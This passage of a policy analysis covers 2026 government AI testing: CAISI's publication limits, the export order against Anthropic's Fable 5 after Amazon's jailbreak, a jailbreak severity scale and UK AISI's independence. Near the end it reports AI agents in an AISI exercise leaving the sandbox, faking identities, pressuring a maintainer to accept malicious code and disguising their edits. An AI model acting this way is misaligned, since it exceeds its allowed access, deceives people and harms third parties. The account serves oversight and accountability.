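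Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the pause, or approved the two reports one at a time. Britain's involvement could explain the Kimi K3 report, since the British could have published it without CAISI, but not the report on GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed alone. A general wish to keep hacking results secret can't be the whole explanation either, because the Kimi K3 report consists of hacking results. A better security argument for treating Chinese and American models differently is that anyone can download an open-weight model and measure it, whereas a report on an unreleased American model could give an attacker new information.

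The reports on Chinese models may have become narrower too. On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick, citing reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate".

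Guidance on methods was not affected. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft until February 22, 2027, and the centre also issued a guide to handling incidents during training and testing. These documents help others test models but don't include CAISI's findings.

Publishing reports only on foreign models creates the selection problem described earlier. Readers would learn which Chinese models trail American ones and which have weak safeguards, but would get no comparable report on the models most Americans use. The bias doesn't favour American companies in every respect, though. The Kimi K3 figures make American models look like much better hacking tools once their safeguards are off.

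None of these accounts alleges that an official changed a result. The evidence concerns only who may publish.

### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected first. On June 26 he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". Budd supported giving the NSA a role and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued for openness largely on competitive grounds. Published findings, he said, help American researchers and developers, and CAISI's reports had shown businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

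Khanna sent his letter after Fall resigned, and it was more hostile. He asked for answers by September 1 on the specific justification for the leadership changes, the deleted web page and the blocked reports, and on whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. In one question he cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, although he had written earlier in the letter that Fall had resigned.

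In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records. But in early November Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents on the voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore had little information about either the results of the government's tests or the rules for running them.

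### A new name and a line to the White House

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because of a government-wide change in terminology. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an existing topic page, had the new wording by September 30. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that the president announced a task force with a matching name on October 4.

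The 2025 renaming had come with a new mission, but this one changed little besides the name. The duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre stayed inside NIST.

The informal reporting line to the White House, which the Associated Press revealed on November 8, mattered more. The AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the story doesn't name the White House office involved. ABC News ran the story under the headline that staff "are reporting" to the White House, but according to the text they have only been asked to. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

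The critics' fear of altered or muted findings has some basis. White House staff have a stake in the industry's performance and the president's reputation, and they could learn of an awkward result before Commerce had decided what to do with it. An informal arrangement also leaves testers unsure whom to obey if the White House and the Commerce secretary disagree, and it may leave no document for Congress to request.

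Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June support this view. Transformer reports that CAISI tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but the tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome, which advisers and business leaders with access to the president decided among themselves. Testers in regular contact with the White House might at least have been heard. Transformer also says Britain's institute has more influence partly because of personal links to the prime minister's office.

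The centre could gain influence inside government while losing public trust. Publishing its evaluations would let it gain that influence without losing trust. Britain's institute, for example, has close links to the prime minister and still publishes evaluations of American models that outsiders can criticise. By early November, closeness to the White House had not brought CAISI a permanent director or a larger appropriation, although the arrangement was too new to judge by its results.

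### Writing the centre into law

Members of both parties have pressed for more testing. Johnson (2026) reported on October 14, in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent tests. The more detailed proposals deal with CAISI's legal status and location.

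The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre and its current duties into law, so that a later administration could not abolish it by order. It would also require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. The House Science Committee approved the bill in late June with the $20 million a year described earlier. Transformer reported that members had wanted more, but House rules stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. As of mid-July the bill had not become law. If it is still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

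A statute would make the centre harder to close, and Transformer says the stability might attract staff. But a statute alone would not have prevented the trouble of 2026. The centre could still lose its director after four days, or be told to hold back a report, unless the law also gave the director a fixed term and the centre a right to publish.

### Moving it out of NIST

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would authorise $100 million for the centre. By mid-July the draft had not been introduced as a bill. Most Democrats found its clause overriding state AI laws too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so the sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. According to Transformer, the section on CAISI might be taken up after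 the November elections.

The move would give CAISI more standing within the department, but it wouldn't separate the testers from export controls or the department's mission of economic growth. It would bring the centre closer to the secretary by removing the NIST director from the chain of command. Some members of the House Science Committee have therefore discussed other departments, including Energy, State and War. The Energy Department has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move there would take CAISI away from the bureau that restricts exports, though its head would still answer to a cabinet member.

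### A laboratory at arm's length

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has proposed a separate laboratory instead. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls for a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that the government pays for and an outside organisation runs under a long-term contract. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages.

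The main argument for it is that a contractor could pay more and hire faster. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most federal employees, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. FAS also expects that the freedom to publish would attract researchers. Even a small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, more than CAISI gets. As an example of a full version, FAS points to the Software Engineering Institute, a similar centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

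The independence of such a laboratory would depend on its contract. FAS cites a panel of experts who thought the best sponsors decide what to study and let the laboratory decide how, which would leave the choice of tests and the number of attempts to the laboratory. But the Commerce Department would be the sponsor, and CAISI would help oversee the work. The department could still choose which models to test and whether to renew the funding. FAS also wants the laboratory to support export promotion and help determine which models might warrant export controls, and it notes complaints that the Energy Department micromanages its own laboratories. To protect publication, the contract would have to let the laboratory release its results without the Commerce Department's approval.

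Recent centres of this kind opened about 18 months after they were first announced, so if Commerce announced one in January 2027, it would probably open around the middle of 2028.

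## June 2026: the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

None of these proposals was in force on June 12, 2026, when a Commerce Department order took two American AI models offline. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier, and Amazon's researchers had since found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Officials thought the weakness was serious enough to justify export controls, while Anthropic and dozens of security experts thought it was minor. No other contested finding in AI is as fully documented, although most of the documentation comes from the parties to the dispute.

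### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went on general release on June 9 with much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

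According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. On Thursday evening and Friday morning, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. Officials then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

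Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. According to Lutnick's statement, it had also agreed to work with the government on the release of future models and to report malicious activity (quoted in Rinehart, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, 2026).

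### Amazon, Commerce, CAISI and Anthropic

Amazon, which found the weakness, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out. Its warning is somewhat more credible because it stood to lose money if the model went offline. But that financial stake doesn't show whether Amazon judged the danger correctly or what it advised. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask for the company's views on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

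The Commerce Department made the decision, and its own testers at CAISI examined the model before the order and the safeguards again afterwards. Anthropic, the company the order affected, was also the public's main source on the technical evidence, because it published the conclusions of its tests while the government published almost nothing.

### What Amazon found

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with a prompting method that led it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos.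 If so, the companies had found far more than Anthropic described. But the government released no evidence for this, and on June 12 Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and wrote, "It's not a jailbreak". She thought the researchers had obtained help that defenders need (Ma 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). Moussouris has advised on international export controls for software, so her opinion carries some weight, but she got the findings from Anthropic.

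Anthropic later treated the technique Amazon had found as a real but minor bypass. It called the behaviour a borderline case that its safeguards blocked out of caution. The dispute was about what an attacker could do with the bypass.

### Whether it was new

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reported that several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It said all eight models it listed for the exploit code could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts likewise said in an open letter that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results.

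This is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was ordinary. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because an attacker who got past the safeguards could have gone further than Amazon did. The flaws in the demonstration were also already known, so finding them is little evidence of the model's ability to find unknown ones. To measure that ability, a tester would have to apply the technique to flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It may have based this claim on such tests, but its post does not describe any.

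Britain's AI Security Institute had bypassed Fable 5's defences before Amazon did. Anthropic's model card reported that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Anthropic also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Both statements can be true if the British jailbreak was narrower. Together they show that Anthropic knew when it launched the model that skilled testers could beat some of its defences.

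How much it matters that a model's ability is new depends on the purpose of the control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches: restricting a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, and restricting any model with a sensitive ability. Nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late, which supports the second approach even though it sounds crude. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence under the first approach and nearly irrelevant under the second, and the department never said which it was using.

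### How severe it was

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak. In its June 30 post, Anthropic distinguished between minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks, and classed Amazon's as minor. It reasoned that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, but also means that some bypasses release only harmless work.

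Anthropic's later list of what Fable 5 should block makes the label less clear-cut. In it, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, but writing exploits as high-risk. The exploit code in Amazon's report therefore looks minor judging by its difficulty, since even Haiku 4.5 could write it, but more serious judging by its type.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that the severity of a jailbreak is a technical question that politicians are badly placed to answer. He wrote that officials had little time or technical background and had political prejudices about Anthropic. His criticism is more telling because he was generally sympathetic to the administration. He also blamed Anthropic for antagonising it.

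### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic called it Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives even experts a significant advantage | Existing tools already do the same |
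| Breadth | Works for many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public | The technique takes months of specialist work to find |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the formula understates the danger, for instance when there is no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

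Capability gain counts for more than the other axes because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets level 0 overall, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have scored high, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

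If Anthropic was right that weaker models matched everything in Amazon's report, the report would probably score 0 on this scale. Anthropic had thus proposed a standard that would have supported its own argument. That isn't necessarily a fault, and Amazon helped draft the standard. CNAS, a security think tank, proposed four axes, which also treat a jailbreak as less serious if the abilities it unlocks are already available. CNAS adds a measure of depth, which is whether a jailbreak works only for one question or also for long tasks the model carries out by itself. It also wanted CAISI and the NSA to do the assessment, whereas Anthropic's draft explains how to score a jailbreak but doesn't appoint anyone outside the industry to do it.

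No final version of the scale appears to have followed the draft by early December, and no government seems to have adopted the scale. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five senators were still asking how the administration would tell isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from unacceptable risks. Anthropic opened a channel for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* called the channel markedly more transparent than usual, since anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, but also narrow, because it covers only hacking.

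### The government's case

Officials were dealing with a product already in use and a warning from a company that knew it well. They reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. Fable 5's safety depended on those safeguards because its underlying model was the one Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that, if the safeguards were easy to break, the risk could be as large as those that prompt intervention in other technologies. A false alarm would cost some weeks of sales, whereas an attack on a hospital or power company might be impossible to undo.

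The administration also said it had tried a milder remedy first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He added that the government had issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic repaired the flaw. Other officials said they had told Anthropic this launch would be the first test of the president's June 2 executive order. They thought Anthropic, despite being so vocal about safety, had dismissed their concerns.

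The department had reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of the jailbreak would have helped attackers until the repair was ready, and officials may have had intelligence they could not release. Neither reason explains why the department published no summary after Anthropic had blocked the technique.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

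### The company's case

Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. The two sides therefore seem to agree that officials asked for a withdrawal and didn't get one, but they disagree about whether officials had given Anthropic enough evidence to act on.

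Anthropic argued more broadly that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to catch the remaining misuse through monitoring, which involved keeping customers' data for 30 days. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

On June 12, Anthropic objected that the order came without a transparent process based on technical facts. It did not object to government power as such. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks.

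### Whether the finding justified the order

On the public evidence, Amazon's finding justified an urgent investigation and perhaps a brief pause of Fable 5. It doesn't seem to justify an 18-day worldwide ban. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret, but its explanation has two other problems.

The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order, which also covered Mythos 5. That product already lacked many of Fable 5's safeguards and went only to trusted partners, so a gap in those safeguards is no reason to restrict it. Concern about foreign access would better explain why the order covered both. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reports that officials had considered export controls a few weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecoms company access to Mythos, and held off when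 Anthropic revoked it. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this. Lutnick's letter of June 26 referred to "diversion risks", which in export control usually means that a product may reach the wrong users.

The other difficulty is that the order seems inconsistent with how the government treated other models. About six weeks earlier, Sacks had welcomed the broad release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he compared to Mythos in ability. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. It could answer that it treated Anthropic differently because officials no longer trusted the company to repair flaws. In that case, the order rested partly on a judgement about the company, which a test of the model could not have confirmed or refuted.

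The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the military's use of its models, so suspicion about the administration's motives was inevitable. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export controls, questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI, but also wrote that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, and found even the Biden administration's AI rules, which he thought flawed, more predictable.

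European politicians worried about depending on American models that Washington could switch off. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thought the order might reflect either a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, but rejected the idea that it was a weapon aimed at Europe.

The order may also make future evaluations harder. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government. CAISI could then lose access because of a decision it didn't make.

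### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect without public rule-making. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had often sent such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

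Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two of the legal authorities the order cited. One, a regulation (15 C.F.R. § 744.22), covers exports for military-intelligence purposes by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, which makes it an odd basis for an order against all foreign nationals. The other, a statute (50 U.S.C. § 4817), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

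The law is unsettled on whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A foreign employee who handles a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, probably receives technology in this sense. A customer who only sends questions and gets answers does not see the weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. The essay treated that argument as strained and called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

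Rozenshtein found the authority more plausible, because some answers might themselves contain controlled information, such as what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered such access. A lawsuit filed on June 23 also challenged the department's reading.

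In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), four House members from both parties asked on June 18 whether the department had followed the statute's consultation and public notice procedures. They also requested the technical evaluations and the names of the bodies that prepared them, and asked whether other models had the same abilities. Kessler later told Congress that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

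### What CAISI found

The public learned of CAISI's verdict on the safeguards from Anthropic, whose June 30 post said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department appears to have published the tests, and officials had told CAISI at the time to pause its public reports. Outsiders therefore can't check how many attempts the testers made, or whether CAISI would have chosen those words.

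Kessler cited CAISI in support of the other side. When a member of Congress asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. These statements may be compatible, because CAISI could have judged the safeguards strong and the underlying model dangerous. Transformer reports that Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the Monday after the White House first responded. Even so, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

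Anthropic's post does not say when CAISI judged the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had reached that verdict by June 12, the department overrode or ignored its own testers, and the verdict would be especially credible because it went against what their superiors wanted. If CAISI reached it during the negotiations, the verdict suited a department that was looking for a way to lift the order.

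The settlement may also have made CAISI, a small office, more dependent on Anthropic. The company promised earlier access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

### What an independent published assessment could have settled

An outside team could have checked quickly whether weaker models reproduced Amazon's results, since Anthropic had made a first comparison by the evening of June 12. Finding out how much a skilled attacker could do with the technique would have taken longer. The team could have published the comparison and its conclusion about severity without revealing the prompts.

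It could also have tested the repair. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and an independent tester could check that too.

An assessment of the model could not have determined whether Anthropic dismissed officials on the phone, whether a foreign group had gained access, whether using a model is legally an export, or how much risk the public should accept. Lutnick could have read a report that eight weaker models did the same thing and still kept Fable 5 offline, but he would have had to defend that as a policy decision.

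## The United Kingdom: a large testing institute that is not a regulator

The dispute over Fable 5 lacked an outside team, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest thing to one. It belongs to another government, it had bypassed the model's safeguards before Amazon did, and it often publishes its findings. But it has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release, so it couldn't have ordered Fable 5 off the market, even in Britain.

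### Testing by agreement

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to hand it over. The developer may also let the testers switch off the model's classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report*, which the institute published in summer 2026 after an accident during its own testing, attributes this privilege to its standing as a "trusted testing partner".

In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave the institute three purposes: to understand the most advanced systems, to help developers strengthen them before release, and to base government policy on independent evidence. The last two can conflict when AISI tests safeguards it helped repair.

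Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that some developers had not given the new institute access to their models before release, despite what companies had agreed at the November 2023 AI summit. A committee of MPs wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused. The situation had improved by May 20, 2026, when a minister told MPs that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, according to the record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That does not necessarily mean AISI had tested every model from those companies.

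That access was less secure than it sounded. Narayan told Parliament on October 12 that the government had spent several weeks working with the labs and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The talks ran from a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. They seem to have worked, since AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan didn't say who had put the access in doubt, but the American order of June 12 had barred all foreign nationals, on its face including AISI's staff, from two Anthropic models. AISI therefore needs the developers to consent and the US government not to block its access.

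### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026, the government broke up the science department, which had housed AISI, and moved much of that department's work to the new business department. AISI went instead to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Henry de Zoete is AISI's director. Narayan, the minister responsible, has a post in both the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends Cabinet.

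The Cabinet Office does not regulate AI companies, so AISI is not an embedded evaluator in the sense used here. But AISI's new parent department does promote AI. According to the same fact sheet, the Cabinet Office leads on getting the civil service to adopt AI, and a new AI Taskforce will pursue growth and public sector reform. A finding that a popular model is easy to hijack could embarrass a department that is urging officials to use it.

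Being closer to the top of government may also get warnings heard sooner, as with CAISI's line to the White House. The Institute for Government, a think tank, was more worried about disruption. It argued that moving the science department's responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus just when the department had got over its difficult start.

In October the government gave AISI an additional £120 million. That is about a sixth of the budget's total for AI safety and British technology firms, which Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put at more than £700 million. HM Treasury said the money was for testing, research and developing technical standards, and mentioned no new legal powers for the institute.

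The same package includes a biosecurity laboratory, separate from AISI, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits may cost the companies much less than that, but the government is still accepting a gift from two companies whose models it tests, and the gift's face value is greater than AISI's new funding.

### What developers get from the arrangement

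When a developer shares a model with AISI, skilled testers attack its safeguards and the developer gets time to fix them. A bad result can't lead to a fine. If AISI could impose fines, the developer's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer its engineers gave the testers, and the company might hand over only what the law required. The testers would then learn less, because they depend on the company's help to remove filters and interpret odd results.

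This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI was no more of a threat to developers in 2024, when some of them withheld their models. Companies may also cooperate because they want good relations with the government, or because they hope to make a law unnecessary. If the second motive matters much, voluntary access depends partly on ministers' willingness to legislate, and companies could give less access once they stop expecting a law.

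AISI has little recourse if a developer gives it a model too late for a proper test, or ignores the result. It can complain to ministers or publish, but either could lead the developer to withhold its next model. Narayan told Parliament in October that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products, yet AISI depends on those companies to give it access voluntarily.

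### Independence from the developers

AISI has become more willing to name companies. In May 2024 it published results for five models without identifying them, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute*. Readers couldn't tell whose model had done badly, so no company had much to dispute. By 2026 AISI was publishing evaluations of named American models, and it joined its US counterpart in a critical assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI needs the American companies far more than it needs Moonshot, so its reports on American models are the better sign of independence.

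The rules for these publications are harder to find. Neither of Narayan's autumn statements explains whether developers see drafts, whether they can ask for cuts, or whether AISI may publish over their objections. There are good reasons to show a developer a draft, since its engineers may spot a mistake in the setup or a detail that would help an attacker. But readers of the finished report can't tell whether the developer corrected an error or got a damaging paragraph removed. Publishing the rules, along with a note of the changes the developer requested, would let readers see the difference.

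Staff moving between government and the companies also raises doubts. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

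ARIA funds research and does not test models for the government, so the case is not evidence about AISI's own staff. But Onwurah's question also applies to them. A tester who hopes to join Anthropic next year can hardly withdraw from every test of an Anthropic model.

### Independence from ministers

In February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. A minister told MPs that the change better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", such as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister added that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) notes that the change followed controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in AI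 safety. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse.

If the minister was right, the new name only described existing work. But ministers decided how to describe it, and they can narrow the institute's subject without changing any results. Outsiders can examine published tests for signs of pressure, but not tests that AISI never ran because its remit no longer covered the subject.

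Parliament had trouble getting a meeting with the institute in summer 2026. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, de Zoete, on September 7 that a July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

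There are innocent explanations. AISI was changing departments that summer and investigating a serious accident. The committee formally oversees the business department, and AISI is no longer part of it. Still, MPs could only write a stern letter and copy it to the minister.

De Zoete did appear on October 13. The committee's witness list, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), shows the director on a panel with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant, and a director general from the business department. This is an ordinary way to question officials, but it would be uncomfortable to say on that panel that the Cabinet Office had held back a report.

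### The accident in AISI's own tests

On the morning of July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had given AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. One agent had gone onto the real internet and proposed malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

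The agent had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get people to run malicious files. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

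The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with seven models. The last column of the table is calculated from AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 (3%) |
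| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of runs went as intended. That is true of 112 out of 122 runs, but the results for Mythos 5 alone are less reassuring. The 21% is not a rate to expect elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, the developers' classifiers were off, and later agents built on what earlier ones had done.

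The institute admitted several faults. It had left internet access open, a choice it had judged acceptable for weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. Some task instructions were wrong and made the tasks appear impossible to complete within the rules, but in other runs agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Nobody monitored the exercise as it ran, and the behaviour had begun on July 25, three days before the alert. AISI said it would restrict internet access, monitor tests in real time, check that tasks were solvable and search past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR, and the two organisations were still discussing the review's scope.

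This is a fairly good record for an office reporting on itself. AISI published the account within about six weeks, named the models of two companies it depends on, and did not put all the blame on them. But the story might well have come out anyway, which makes the disclosure weaker evidence of candour. The agents had left traces on a public website and approached real people, and GitHub had to help clean up.

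AISI was also lenient on itself in places. It wrote that the behaviour had surfaced in a "controlled evaluation", although for three days nobody at the institute knew what the agents were doing. Narayan, the minister, was blunter in September, when he grouped the accident with others at OpenAI and Anthropic and told Parliament that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them all.

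### The committee's proposal

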